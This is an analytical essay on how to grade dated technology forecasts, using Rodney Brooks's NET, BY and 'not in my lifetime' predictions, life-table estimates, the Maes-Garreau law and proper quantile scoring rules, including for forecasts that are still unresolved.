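The rest of the table favours the first reading, because Brooks split two other robot technologies into stages and gave every stage a NET. His comment on this row favours the other reading. He wrote that devices such as Google Home and Amazon Echo already existed, so there would be "a fast track from lab demo to wide spread deployment". That is a reason to expect the agent soon, and would be an odd argument for a lower limit.

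In January 2024 Brooks judged that half of the prediction had come true. People could talk aloud to ChatGPT, and it did not fall into recognisable patterns, but it had no lasting memory. Two years later he wrote, "I was too optimistic." If he is right that no such agent existed by the end of 2025, the grade depends on the missing label. The prediction was a hit under NET 2025 and a miss under either of the other readings. To his credit, Brooks counted it as a miss, but a less scrupulous forecaster could have waited for the outcome and then picked the reading that suited him.

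### "Off on timing"

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasters. The experts he studied often excused failed predictions by saying they were merely "off on timing", meaning that the event had not happened yet but would.

This excuse is easiest to make after a missed BY, or after a window that closes before the event arrives, because the event is still possible and nobody can show that it won't come next year. It is much harder to make after a broken NET, because the event has already happened. The sceptic can say that it came only slightly early, or argue that it wasn't really the event he meant.

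Brooks has been strict with other people about this. In January 2021 he asked whether the pandemic excused forecasters whose technologies had not arrived in 2020, and answered, "No, I will not let you play that game." He argued that optimistic predictions fail because forecasters underestimate the unexpected. If Covid is an excuse, so is a problem that was harder than expected or a product that nobody wanted. He mostly held himself to this standard in July 2026, when he explained at length how a change of plan at NASA had drawn Blue Origin away from tourism, said that external events happen all the time, and accepted the miss.

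In the colour key Brooks printed with his tables, red means "provably wrong" and too pessimistic, while blue means only that he was "overly optimistic". But a BY whose deadline has passed without the event is just as provably wrong as a NET whose event came early. The key also allows a paler blue for NETs that were correct but whose events still hadn't happened years later. In January 2022 he marked the driverless freeway lane as too optimistic on these grounds, in effect grading himself against an upper limit he had never written down.

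The excuse of being off on timing works badly for a date bracket. Somebody who predicts that a government will fall within five years makes a claim about politics as well as dates, and the political claim may hold even if the date is wrong. A BY prediction for a technology that everyone expects eventually is almost entirely about timing, so if the timing is wrong, nearly all of the prediction is wrong. Some predictions still miss by more than others, and a record that includes the arrival date shows by how much. SpaceX flew its crew two years after the scheduled date, while by Brooks's reading Audi's full autonomy was still missing more than eight years after its own.

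"Off on timing" also becomes a testable claim if the forecaster supplies a new date. General Motors has done this for decades, according to a list of its promises that Brooks reproduces from Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*. At the 1939 World's Fair, GM promised autonomous vehicles by 1960. It promised them again at the 1964 fair, and in 2010 GM and the Chinese car maker SAIC promised them by 2030.

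## "Not in my lifetime": a limit tied to the speaker

Someone who says "not in my lifetime" may mean that an event won't happen before some fixed year, that it won't happen before he dies, or that it will practically never happen. With T as the arrival date and D as the date of the speaker's death, the three claims compare as follows:

| Meaning | Claim | Wrong if the event comes | Settled as right |
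|---|---|---|---|
| Not before a fixed year | T ≥ 1 January 2050 | Before 2050 | On 1 January 2050 |
| Not before the speaker dies | T > D | While the speaker is alive | On the day he dies |
| Practically never | No stated limit | At any time, though a speaker can say that centuries don't count | Never |

Brooks ties NIML ("not in my lifetime") to a fixed year. His 2018 post gives 1 January 2050 as the furthest date he will consider, so the label means that an event will not happen before then. His 95th birthday falls a few days earlier but does not affect the grading. A NIML prediction would be wrong if the event happened in 2045, even if Brooks had died in 2040, and right if it first happened in 2052, even if he were still alive.

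Brooks labels six rows NIML, and the label does not distinguish an event he expects in 2055 from one he expects in 2500. One row is for flying cars reaching 0.1% of all American cars, or about 260,000 vehicles. He gave a tenth of that number a date of no earlier than 2042, so here NIML may mean only "some years after 2042". For rockets that carry passengers anywhere on Earth in about an hour, it is closer to "practically never", because he comments that this needs a major breakthrough "of which we currently have no inkling". The other four rows are for cars carried under a city on pallets at over 100 mph, an accident in which a car has to apply a solution to the trolley problem (the philosophers' puzzle about whom to sacrifice), a robot with any real idea of its own existence, and regular service between two cities by Hyperloop, which would send passenger capsules through tubes at hundreds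 of miles an hour.

Brooks also uses the phrase in its personal sense. In an addendum to his January 2026 scorecard, he discusses Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid robot company Agility Robotics, who believes his company is on a long road to general-purpose robots. Brooks doubts that the company will get there "in even Jonathan's lifetime" and adds that Hurst is much younger than Brooks himself. If Hurst lives past 2050, this is a stronger claim than any NIML in the tables, but how much stronger depends on how long he lives, which nobody knows.

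### How long a lifetime is

Brooks's fixed date of 2050 is nearly fourteen years after the likely end of his life, as estimated from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*. This is a period table, which applies the death rates of a single year to the rest of a person's life. The 2021 table, reproduced in the Florida Department of Children and Families' *Life Expectancy Table*, gives a man of 63 another 18.31 years on average. Counted from 1 January 2018, those years end in the spring of 2036.

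His chance of reaching 95 takes more work. If deaths fall evenly through each year, the chance of surviving from age x to age x + 1 follows from the life expectancies e at the two ages:

p(x) = (e(x) − 0.5) / (e(x + 1) + 0.5)

At 63 this gives 17.81 / 18.13, or 98.2%. Multiplying the fourteen yearly chances from 63 to 76 gives a 67% chance of reaching 77. After that, death rates can be approximated by the Gompertz law, a standard formula in which they rise exponentially with age. A rise of about 11% per year of age fits the table's figure of 9.49 years for a man of 77, and implies that about 9% of such men reach 95. The chance for a man of 63 is therefore about 0.67 × 0.09, or 6%.

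The 6% figure is probably low for Brooks, because 2021 was a pandemic year. Life expectancy at birth for American men was 73.5 years in that table, against 76.2 in the National Center for Health Statistics' *United States Life Tables, 2018* (2020). The chance would rise to about 8% if every death rate after 63 were a tenth lower, and to about 10% if every rate were a fifth lower. A retired professor and company founder is also likely to outlive the average man. But even if his chance were 12%, the odds would be about seven to one against his being alive on the date set for his NIMLs.

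The choice between a fixed year and a death date also changes how bold the prediction is. With the 20-sided die from earlier, a limit at 2050 holds about 19% of the time, but a limit at the death of a 63-year-old man holds about 43%, because he will probably die well before 2050. By fixing the date, Brooks made his claim considerably easier to refute than an ordinary "not in my lifetime" would have been.

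The ordinary phrase also gives a different date for each person who uses it. On the same table, people who said it on 1 January 2018 would on average have meant these years:

| Speaker | Years left on average | Year in which they run out |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 77 | 9.49 | 2027 |
| Man of 63 | 18.31 | 2036 |
| Woman of 63 | 21.29 | 2039 |
| Boy of 17 | 57.22 | 2075 |

If the event came in 2050, the man of 77 would almost certainly have been right and the boy would probably have been wrong, although they had said the same words on the same day. A newspaper that quotes a scientist saying "not in my lifetime" should therefore print her age. Even then, readers may not be able to tell when she expects the event. One reader of the 2018 post thought he might live another thirty years and had given up hope of meeting a self-aware android. He guessed that the first one would arrive in 2140, about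 ninety years after he expected to die.

### Living to be wrong

A lower limit can be proved wrong at any time before its date, but it can't be proved right until that date arrives. Brooks may therefore live to see one of his NIMLs proved wrong, but he will probably not live to see one proved right. In the personal version of the phrase, the limit is the speaker's own death, so he can't live to see the prediction proved right.

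This makes the personal version better for accountability in one respect. A "not in my lifetime" prediction can fail only while the speaker is alive to concede, whereas a robot that understood its own existence in 2045 might refute Brooks's dated version after his death.

Most of the rows can be judged without Brooks's concession. Anyone will be able to check whether a Hyperloop runs between two cities in 2049, and Brooks expected copies of his post to survive elsewhere on the internet. The vaguer rows would be harder to judge without him, because he knows what he meant by them. He predicted in 2018 that people would claim his events had already happened and that he would need to argue back. After his death, somebody else would have to decide what counts as "any real idea" of one's own existence, and Brooks couldn't contradict them. He could reduce the problem by writing a fuller test for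 each of the remaining rows and naming a younger person to apply it.

A forecaster who expects to be dead by the due date also risks little embarrassment if the prediction turns out wrong. This is a small worry for most of Brooks's list, because 32 of his 36 NETs fall due by 1 January 2036, just after he turns 81. By the calculation above, a man of 63 had a slightly better than even chance of living that long. Brooks wrote "let's see if I am still coherent enough to do this" about reviewing his five newer predictions, which also run out on 1 January 2036.

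### The opposite suspicion

Enthusiasts face a similar accusation, that they expect great technologies to arrive just in time to benefit them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, called this the "Maes-Garreau law" in 2007, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau, who had influenced his thinking. Applied to AI, the law is that experts predict it will arrive towards the end of their own lives, perhaps because they hope it will save them from dying.

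Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether forecasters tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used a database of 257 AI predictions, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, and using his judgement on phrases such as "within thirty years". For the 55 predictions where the forecaster's year of death could also be estimated, they subtracted that year from the predicted arrival of AI. If the hypothesis were right, most of the differences would be close to zero.

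Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death on either side. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the evidence did not support the law. They gave no figure for how many would fall in that range by chance. As a rough estimate, if the predictions had been scattered evenly over the sixty years centred on the expected death, about nine would have fallen in the middle ten, and twelve is not much more than that in a sample this small.

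The result counts against the idea that predicted dates cluster near the end of the forecaster's life. It is less informative about the looser suspicion that people want AI to come while they are alive. A 30-year-old forecaster who expects AI in twenty years will probably live to enjoy it for decades, but the test counts his prediction as evidence against the law.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a rival explanation, that forecasters always place AI 15 to 25 years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 by non-experts, and 15 old predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but too distant for anyone to prove him wrong during his current career. The two explanations are hard to tell apart for older forecasters, because a man of 60 has about 20 years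 to live on the 2021 table, and a prediction of "twenty years" would fit both.

When somebody predicted AI "by" a year and gave no other estimate, Armstrong also recorded that year as the estimate. A forecaster who said "by 2040" may have expected AI in 2025, so recording 2040 could wrongly place his prediction after his own expected death. People who said only "not in my lifetime" would have given Armstrong no year to record, so his test is a poor guide to whether sceptics put AI conveniently beyond their own deaths.

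That suspicion deserves to be taken as seriously as Kelly's. A sceptic who says "not in my lifetime" is even less likely to be held to account than an enthusiast who makes a twenty-year forecast. The charge applies less to Brooks than to most, because he chose so many dates that he could expect to live to see.

### A hundred years at Go

In 1997, a few months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at the board game Go. Almost no adult lives another hundred years. Hut, who played Go himself, pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. About nineteen years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to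 one.

Hut said "may", so strictly he named a possibility, not a limit. If we read this as "no earlier than 2097", he was off by 81 years. His observation about beginners was sound, but he used it to estimate how long it would take to find better methods, when it only showed how weak the programs of 1997 were.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress through a lot of hard work and money, from "insight", which is progress that needs a new idea. People can often predict grind reasonably well. Even video games, which involve plenty of creative work, usually appear near their announced dates. But mathematicians seldom say when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from the nineteenth century, because they know they can't tell. When a technology depends on a new idea, saying "not in my lifetime" is as hard to justify as promising it by a certain date, since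 the idea may come next year.

Some denials hold for a very long time. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has ever built one. Armstrong and Sotala use such machines as their example of a valid negative prediction, because they would break the law of conservation of energy. No comparable law ruled out a computer that plays Go. Brooks based his limit on electric cars, which seems certain to hold for its full nine years, on how slowly he expected manufacturers and buyers to change.

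Two or three cases can't show how often denials fail, and famous ones are especially misleading. Armstrong and Sotala open their discussion of predictions with a line attributed to a Boeing engineer about an aircraft that held ten people: "There will never be a bigger plane built." People repeat it because it is funny. A denial that holds produces no event and usually no anecdote. Suppose that 5 denials in 100 fail and that writers quote each failure twenty times as often as each success. Failures would then make up just over half of the quotations, and a reader would conclude that sceptics are wrong about half the time.

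The remedy is a list that somebody wrote before the outcomes were known. Brooks's six NIMLs are a short list of this kind. None has failed so far, but that is weak evidence because most of the 32 years are still to come. The distinction between grind and insight suggests trusting his Hyperloop prediction more than his rocket prediction. Nobody can date a breakthrough "of which we currently have no inkling", so the rocket prediction rests on the kind of reasoning that failed for Go.

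### Calling Hyperloop 26 years early

In the 2018 post, Brooks explained his Hyperloop date by listing work that engineers had not yet begun. They would have to seal the capsules and supply air for the whole journey, let one capsule pass a station where another had stopped, and rescue passengers stuck a hundred miles from the nearest exit. Ground movement would shift the tube about a centimetre a year. Seats, route rights, pricing and insurance also had to be settled. He thought there might be a significant demonstration before 2050, but not a commercially viable passenger service.

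Hyperloop One, the best-funded company in the field, shut down at the end of 2023. In his next scorecard, Brooks (2024) marked the row as correct, "26 years early", saying that nobody was still working on the idea in an operating company. He repeated the claim in 2026, writing in July that the last of the companies had gone out of business and "that particular fantasy is dead", and in August that all the companies formed to commercialise Hyperloop had shut down.

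He was mistaken about the companies. The Dutch firm Hardt Hyperloop was still operating when he judged the row in January 2024, and went bankrupt only in early 2026, according to NL-Aid's *EU omarmt hyperloop*. It was back in November. IO+'s *Hardt Hyperloop makes a comeback with a multi-million investment* (2026) reports that an American investor led a funding round of several million euros, that only one company in the Hardt group had gone bankrupt, and that Germany's research minister intends to set aside €100 million for Hyperloop. Swisspod, a Swiss-American company, reached 146 km/h with a test capsule in Colorado in May 2026, according to Marica's *Romanian co-founded Swisspod sets new hyperloop speed record, begins next-generation capsule development*.

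None of this makes the prediction much less likely to come true. Swisspod's record is slower than an ordinary express train, and Hardt's test tube in Veendam is 420 metres long. NL-Aid puts the cost of a line at €20 million to €36 million per kilometre, excluding stations, land and vehicles. At those prices, the German money would pay for three to five kilometres, and a 500-kilometre line between two cities would cost €10 billion to €18 billion. People who sell a technology tend to give early dates, but even Hardt's chief executive did not expect the first longer routes before the 2030s.

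Even if every company had closed, the claim would still be open, because Brooks predicted that no regular service would run before 2050, and a new company or a government could still try to build one. The closures would make that much less likely, which may justify grading the claim early if the grader states his confidence and reopens it when the facts change. When Brooks writes that the fantasy is dead, he moves from "not before 2050" to "practically never", which the closure of some companies supports even less well.

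Brooks also gives the best example against his own position. In the August post where he writes off Hyperloop, he describes the sixty years of research between the first dominant type of artificial neuron and today's chatbots. He writes that people declared the approach dead many times, but a few stubborn researchers carried on.

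## Scoring limits that carry no probability

Brooks (2020) grades his predictions with colours, using rules that he repeated in January 2021. Green means "entirely accurate", while red and blue mark dates that were too pessimistic or too optimistic. For the two kinds of limit, the rules work out like this:

| Colour | NET | BY |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The event did not happen before the named year | The event happened by the end of the named year |
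| Red | The event happened before the named year | Cannot occur |
| Blue | Cannot occur | The named year ended without the event |
| Pale blue | Green at first, but the event is still missing years later | Not used |

Since 2025, Brooks has also used a grade called "hemming and hawing" for events that look like what he ruled out but, in his view, fall short of it.

The first red date appeared in January 2021. Brooks had predicted that venture capitalists would not realize before 2021 that a good investment needs more than "X + Deep Learning". He now admitted that many of them already had, and that he had written the row out of frustration with them. No reader could have proved him wrong, because in 2018 he had noted beside the row that nobody would be able to tell exactly when investors changed their minds.

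The colours show the direction of an error but not its size. A NIML would turn the same red whether its event came in 2019 or in 2049. Pale blue does take size into account, but Brooks never said how many years late an event has to be. The freeway lane for driverless cars turned pale blue only a year after its date. There is no pale red for BY dates that were far too late, so if he had written BY 2060 for something that happened in 2019, the date would be green.

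### Thirty-six out of thirty-six

A forecaster can raise a list's hit rate, the share of its resolved predictions that were correct, by making safe claims. In January 2020 Brooks reported that none of his predictions had turned out too pessimistic, so by his own grading at that time none of the events behind his 36 NETs had happened before 2020. Anyone who had copied those 36 entries on 1 January 2018 and changed every date to 2020 would have scored 36 out of 36 within two years, without knowing anything about robotics or spaceflight.

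The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, a hit rate of 94%. That is more impressive the more people disagreed with him beforehand. His first prediction for 2026 is that artificial general intelligence will not arrive in 2026 or 2027, which in Brooks's terms is NET 2028. He doubts many people would publicly disagree, though he says they might have a few months earlier. If the prediction comes true, it will add as much to his hit rate as one that nearly everyone had rejected.

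### How many failures to expect

A perfect hit rate can indicate a fault. If a forecaster is 90% sure of each of his claims, about one in ten should fail, and if none ever does, he should have been more confident or more daring. Nobody can check calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that come true, on a single claim. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, give the example of an analyst who thinks a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. If the candidate loses, it is hard to tell poor judgement from bad luck, but over many 70% forecasts, about 70% should come true.

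Suppose that a forecaster publishes 20 NETs on unrelated events and is 90% sure of each one. About two should fail. The chance that none fails is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a perfect record would be mildly surprising. For other levels of confidence the figures are:

| Confidence in each NET | Failures to expect in 20 | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
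| 80% | 4 | 1% |

A reader who sees 20 correct NETs out of 20 can be fairly sure that they deserved more than 80% confidence, but can't tell whether 90%, 95% or 99% would have been right. If 50 out of 50 were correct, the reader could be fairly sure that 90% was too low as well, because 50 NETs with a 90% chance each would all be correct only about 0.5% of the time.

Brooks gives no percentages, so his record cannot be compared with stated probabilities. He was clearly surer of some rows than of others. In January 2020 he worried that one of his dated predictions might be too pessimistic, but declined to say which. Two years later he wrote of electric cars reaching 30% of US sales, "It may happen sooner than 2027. But not by much." He was admitting that his NET might fail, yet that row has the same label as rows where he had no such doubts.

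Percentages alone would not stop a forecaster from playing safe. The person who changed every date to 2020 could have added "99% sure" to each entry and looked well calibrated. A useful score has to account for both the forecaster's confidence and how daring the predictions are.

### A limit as a quantile

A forecaster who is 90% confident in NET 2032 puts 90% of the probability on 2032 or later and the other 10% on earlier dates. This makes 2032 his 10% quantile, the date before which he puts 10% of the probability. In general, if he holds a NET at q with confidence c, then

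P(T < q) = 1 − c

and q is the (1 − c) quantile of the arrival date. For a BY, the last day of the named year is the c quantile.

Such limits can be far apart even when the forecaster knows the odds exactly. For the 20-sided die, rolled once a year from 2018, NET 2020 and BY 2062 are each right about 90% of the time. The event is about as likely as not to have happened by the end of 2031, but a forecaster who wanted to be 90% sure of each limit would have to give a window of 43 calendar years.

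Quantiles also clarify the ambiguity in Brooks's comments on his own dates. His "NET 2027" for electric cars could mean either a 10% or a 50% quantile. If it was his 10% quantile, he saw a 90% chance that they would take longer, so a long delay would not count against his forecast. If it was his 50% quantile, 2027 was an estimate, and a ten-year delay would be a substantial error.

Quantiles work even for events that may never happen, since "never" counts as later than any date. A forecaster who gives flying cars a 40% chance of ever going on sale cannot give a date for his 50% quantile, but he can still name a date before which he puts 10% of the probability. If he thinks the chance is below 10%, his 10% limit is "never".

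### What early and late arrivals cost

Statisticians score quantiles with a simple formula, often called the pinball loss. For a quantile at level a, a limit q and an arrival date t, the cost is

(1 − a)(q − t) if t falls before q

a(t − q) otherwise

The cost comes out in years, and lower is better. With a = 0.1, a bold limit of 2032 and a timid one of 2019 compare as follows:

| Limit | Event arrives in 2024 | Event arrives in 2040 |
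|---|---|---|
| NET 2032 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 |
| NET 2019 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 21 = 2.1 |

On a hit rate, NET 2019 is right whether the event comes in 2024 or 2040, so it never does worse than NET 2032. On the quantile score, it does much better than NET 2032 if the event comes in 2024 but worse if it comes in 2040, because its limit is then 21 years before the event. Brooks tries to mark the same kind of shortfall by eye with pale blue.

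At 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.9 for each year the event comes before the limit and 0.1 for each year it comes after. If Piet Hut's estimate of a hundred years for Go is read as NET 2097 at that confidence, its penalty was 72.9 when AlphaGo won in 2016, about the same as the total for 91 limits whose events each came eight years after the named date. If electric cars reach 30% of US sales in 2040, the penalty for NET 2027 will be 1.3, while NET 2039 would have received only 0.1.

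The level has to be fixed before the forecaster picks his date. At a = 0.5, early and late years carry the same penalty, so NET 2032 gets a penalty of 4 whether the event comes in 2024 or 2040. A reader can assume that Brooks meant 10% and score him accordingly, but if he was really giving estimates, the score will penalize him too little when events are late and too much when they are early.

### Why honesty is the best strategy

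A proper scoring rule is one on which a forecaster does best, in expectation, by reporting what he believes. The quantile score has this property, and a short argument shows why. Suppose that a forecaster is thinking of moving his limit a year later. If the event comes before the limit, the move costs him an extra 0.9. If it comes after, the move saves him 0.1. Writing p for the chance that it comes before, he should move the limit as long as

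0.9p < 0.1(1 − p)

which means as long as p is below 10%. Once p goes above 10%, he should move it back. His expected cost is lowest at the date before which he really puts 10% of the probability, so he gains nothing by exaggerating or playing safe.

Gneiting and Raftery (2007) prove a more general result in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (they count rewards instead of penalties, which only reverses the sign). A grader can convert the dates to another scale before scoring, and the score stays proper as long as later dates never get lower values. The choice of scale matters for very late events. In plain years, NET 2032 gets a penalty of 46.8 if the event arrives in 2500, which outweighs everything else on the list. With the natural logarithm of the years since 2018, the penalty is about 0.35, less than half the 0.76 for an arrival in 2024. Either scale is legitimate,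 but the grader should choose one before seeing the results.

The theory of proper scoring is much older than the prediction lists it could now be applied to. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers developed proper scoring in the 1970s to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology, and an early mathematical treatment dates from 1956.

Gneiting and Raftery also give a rule for scoring windows. When the forecaster is 90% sure of each limit, the penalty is the width of the window plus ten times the distance by which the event misses it. Brooks's five-year window for weekly suborbital flights, from the start of 2022 to the end of 2026, would have had a penalty of 5 if he had been right. If the flights reach that rate at the start of 2029, the penalty will be 25. A window stretched to the end of 2035 would have a penalty of 14 in either case. Under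 this rule, a narrow window that misses can receive a larger penalty than a wide one that succeeds, whereas a grader who counts the two dates separately gives every window at least one hit.

### While the event is still missing

Many of the events on Brooks's list have no arrival date yet. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they study how long patients live and some are still alive at the end of the study. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) gives a form of the quantile score for this situation. The grader fixes a cut-off date and replaces both the arrival date and the limit with the cut-off wherever they are later. With a cut-off of 1 January 2027, the two limits from before have these costs:

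| Limit | Event arrived in 2024 | No event by the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| NET 2032 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0 |
| NET 2019 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 |

The grader must cap the limit as well as the arrival date. If the grader entered a missing event as 2027 but left the limit at 2032, the forecaster would receive a penalty of 4.5 for a prediction that had held so far. Capping both also reduces the penalty for the 2024 arrival from 7.2 to 2.7. This is fair because in 2027 nobody can yet see the late arrivals that would reward the forecaster for choosing 2032 over 2027. Once the cut-off reaches 2032, he receives the full penalty of 7.2.

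The cut-off also has to be fixed in advance, or a forecaster could stop keeping score whenever his record looked good. A fixed yearly date, such as Brooks's 1 January, prevents this.

Improvised solutions are risky because adapting a proper scoring rule can make it improper. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is proper for ordinary forecasts, but *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) reports that two adaptations researchers widely use for unfinished studies are not, and credits the finding to Rindt and colleagues. The same paper proves that one adaptation of the pinball loss is proper under a certain condition.

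### Rows that stand or fall together

The figures for 20 NETs assumed the events were unrelated, but many of Brooks's predictions are linked. He gave NET 2022 for the first driverless taxi service with marked pick-up points, NET 2025 for more ambitious services in ten major cities and NET 2028 for services in 50 of the 100 biggest. Companies must serve one city before they can serve ten, and ten before they can serve 50. If engineers can't get the first service working, all three predictions come true for the same reason.

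In the extreme case, 20 "no earlier than" predictions all depend on a single event that has a 90% chance of not coming too early. The average number of failures is still two, but the forecaster will have either none or 20. His chance of a perfect record is 90%, compared with 12% if the predictions were independent. If the 20 fall into five independent groups of four, each depending on its own event, the chance is 59%.

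By a rough count, 21 of Brooks's 36 NETs belong to nine chains in which a later step depends on an earlier one. One chain runs from a laboratory robot that can find its way around a home to an affordable product, and another from cargo on Mars to a colony. Counting each chain once leaves at most 24 separate tests. The real number is lower, because several chains and standalone NETs depend on the same self-driving technology.

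Friedman and colleagues had the same problem on a much larger scale. Many of their 888,328 forecasts concerned the same questions or came from people updating their earlier answers. They therefore averaged the scores on each question and treated their data as 380 observations. Anyone grading Brooks could likewise average the scores within each chain. This loses some information, because once a first taxi service is running, the row on ten cities separately tests how quickly such services spread.

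Linked questions also encourage gambling. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a forecaster in 2023 predicting American politics in 2025 who thinks the presidential election is a coin toss. He can pick a winner and answer every other question as if that candidate had already won. Half the time he will do terribly, but the other half he will probably beat everyone who gave honest probabilities. A proper score gives the honest forecaster the best average, but not necessarily the best chance of coming first. Eleven of Brooks's NETs are about self-driving cars, so a sceptic who gave them all very late dates would in effect be making one large bet, which would look like eleven good predictions if it succeeded.

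### Counting before the dates arrive

Before its date, a NET can only fail and a BY can only succeed. Anyone who adds up the results partway through is therefore looking at a skewed sample. Suppose that on 1 January 2018 a forecaster publishes 32 NETs, one for each year from 2019 to 2050, and that each is about a separate event with its own yearly roll of the 20-sided die. By 1 January 2026 eight of the dates have come, and on average 6.4 of those predictions are right and 1.6 wrong. Of the 24 predictions that are not yet due, about eight have already failed and none can have succeeded. The hit rate depends heavily on what the grader includes:

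| Predictions counted | Expected hit rate |
|---|---|
| Everything that has resolved by 1 January 2026 | 40% |
| Only the eight whose dates have come | 80% |
| All 32, on 1 January 2050 | 48% |

The 40% is too low because the distant limits have had time to fail but not to succeed. The 80% is a fair record of the short-range limits, but not a basis for expecting the same from the long-range ones. Counting every resolved BY makes the forecaster look too good, because any BY that resolves before its deadline is a success.

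This bias appears in tests of language models as forecasters, which often use old questions whose answers the researchers already know. Paleka and colleagues compare the model to somebody who meets a time traveller from 2035 and has to say whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 the traveller could not yet know that it was no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way and so required no forecasting. One of these questions was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036.

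The bias also runs in the other direction. In 2021 somebody could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 in 2026. By 2025 the answer was known to be no, but a yes could not have been known until 2026. A prediction that she would die no earlier than 2026 would have had the same defect as Brooks's distant NETs, since by 2025 it could have failed but not succeeded.

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the grader could have confirmed the answer by now, whichever answer turned out to be true. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies a similar rule to questions from forecasting platforms, using only those that resolved between 1 May and 15 August 2024 and were originally due to resolve in that period. Under such a rule, a date-bracketed prediction counts only once its date has come, even if the outcome was known years earlier. The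 capped quantile score discards less data, because the grader can include every row at every cut-off.

### What early calls add

An early call can only be a judgment that an event will not happen in time, because an event that has already happened settles its row. Such a call makes a NET right or a BY wrong, so early calls push the tally in the opposite direction from the bias described above. Of the seven early calls Brooks made in July 2026, six marked NETs as correct and one marked a BY as missed.

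Brooks has done this from the start. In January 2019, a year early, he called his NET 2020 prediction for the tourist trip around the Moon, because SpaceX had moved the trip to a rocket it was still developing and now predicted 2023. Two of his July 2026 calls were on robots he had dated NET 2028, one that helps old people with several physical tasks and one that carries parcels into a house. He made both calls 18 months early because he had seen no real progress in at least eight of the ten years. He knew of no robot that could reliably do even one of the tasks for old people. For parcels, he pointed to a 2019 film in which a humanoid robot gets out of a van and climbs three steps to a front door, and said that engineers were not much closer to making even this real. A third July 2026 call, on taxis in 50 cities, depends partly on what counts as driverless.

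Both calls will probably hold, because for either to fail, a company would need to go from no convincing demonstration to a working product in a year and a half. Eight quiet years are not conclusive, though, since scores on the Winograd test rose from barely better than guessing in 2018 to about 90% by November 2019. If each of the six NETs he called early had an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 11%.

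A bigger worry is that Brooks chooses which rows to close. A forecaster who closes the safe rows early and lets the doubtful ones run will have a better record in the meantime than he deserves. Preventing this requires applying the same test to every open row, which Brooks did not do. The lack of a demonstration makes a NET safer, and Brooks gave it as his reason for closing the parcel row as correct. But he wrote that his NETs of 2030 and 2035 for robots that can get around a home were "in real danger" because nobody had shown such a robot even in a laboratory. He seems once again to have treated his lower limits as estimates.

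Graders can avoid the problem by publishing one tally with early calls and one without. They don't need early calls if they use the capped quantile score. If the parcel robot has not arrived by a cut-off of 1 January 2027, the forecast "no earlier than 2028" receives no penalty on that date, whether or not anyone has declared the row closed.

### Measuring against other people's dates

A penalty of 0.8 means little unless we can compare it with another forecaster's penalty on the same event. Suppose that SpaceX, which had promised to land cargo on Mars by 2022, does so in 2030. At the 10% level, Brooks's NET 2026 gets a penalty of 0.4 and a limit of 2022 gets 0.8, so Brooks is ahead by 0.4. This comparison understates SpaceX's penalty, because SpaceX presumably thought 2022 a likely date and would have put its 10% quantile earlier.

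The verdict on a limit can depend on which rival forecast it is compared with. Brooks had predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027 (NET 2027). In 2021 a critic cited this as proof that he was a pessimist whose views on self-driving cars could not be trusted. Brooks replied in January 2022 that electric cars had made up 1.7% of US sales in 2020, up from 1.4% in 2019, and would need about four doublings in seven years to reach 30%. At that single year's growth rate, the share would have reached 30% in about 2035. His limit was bold compared with his critic's expectations but timid compared with this simple extrapolation. The share actually grew faster than the extrapolation, multiplying almost fivefold by 2025, but still too slowly to reach 30% before 2027.

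These comparisons need forecasts recorded at the time. Brooks noticed in January 2021 that some of his predictions now looked "more like 'of course'", although in 2018 readers had found the dates surprisingly late. A grader relying on memory in 2026 would probably give him too little credit. Likewise, an extrapolation should use only figures available when he made the prediction.

### What the missing number is worth

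Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. In their written report to President Kennedy, they described this as "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman and colleagues tell this story to introduce the first systematic test of what forecasters lose by being vague.

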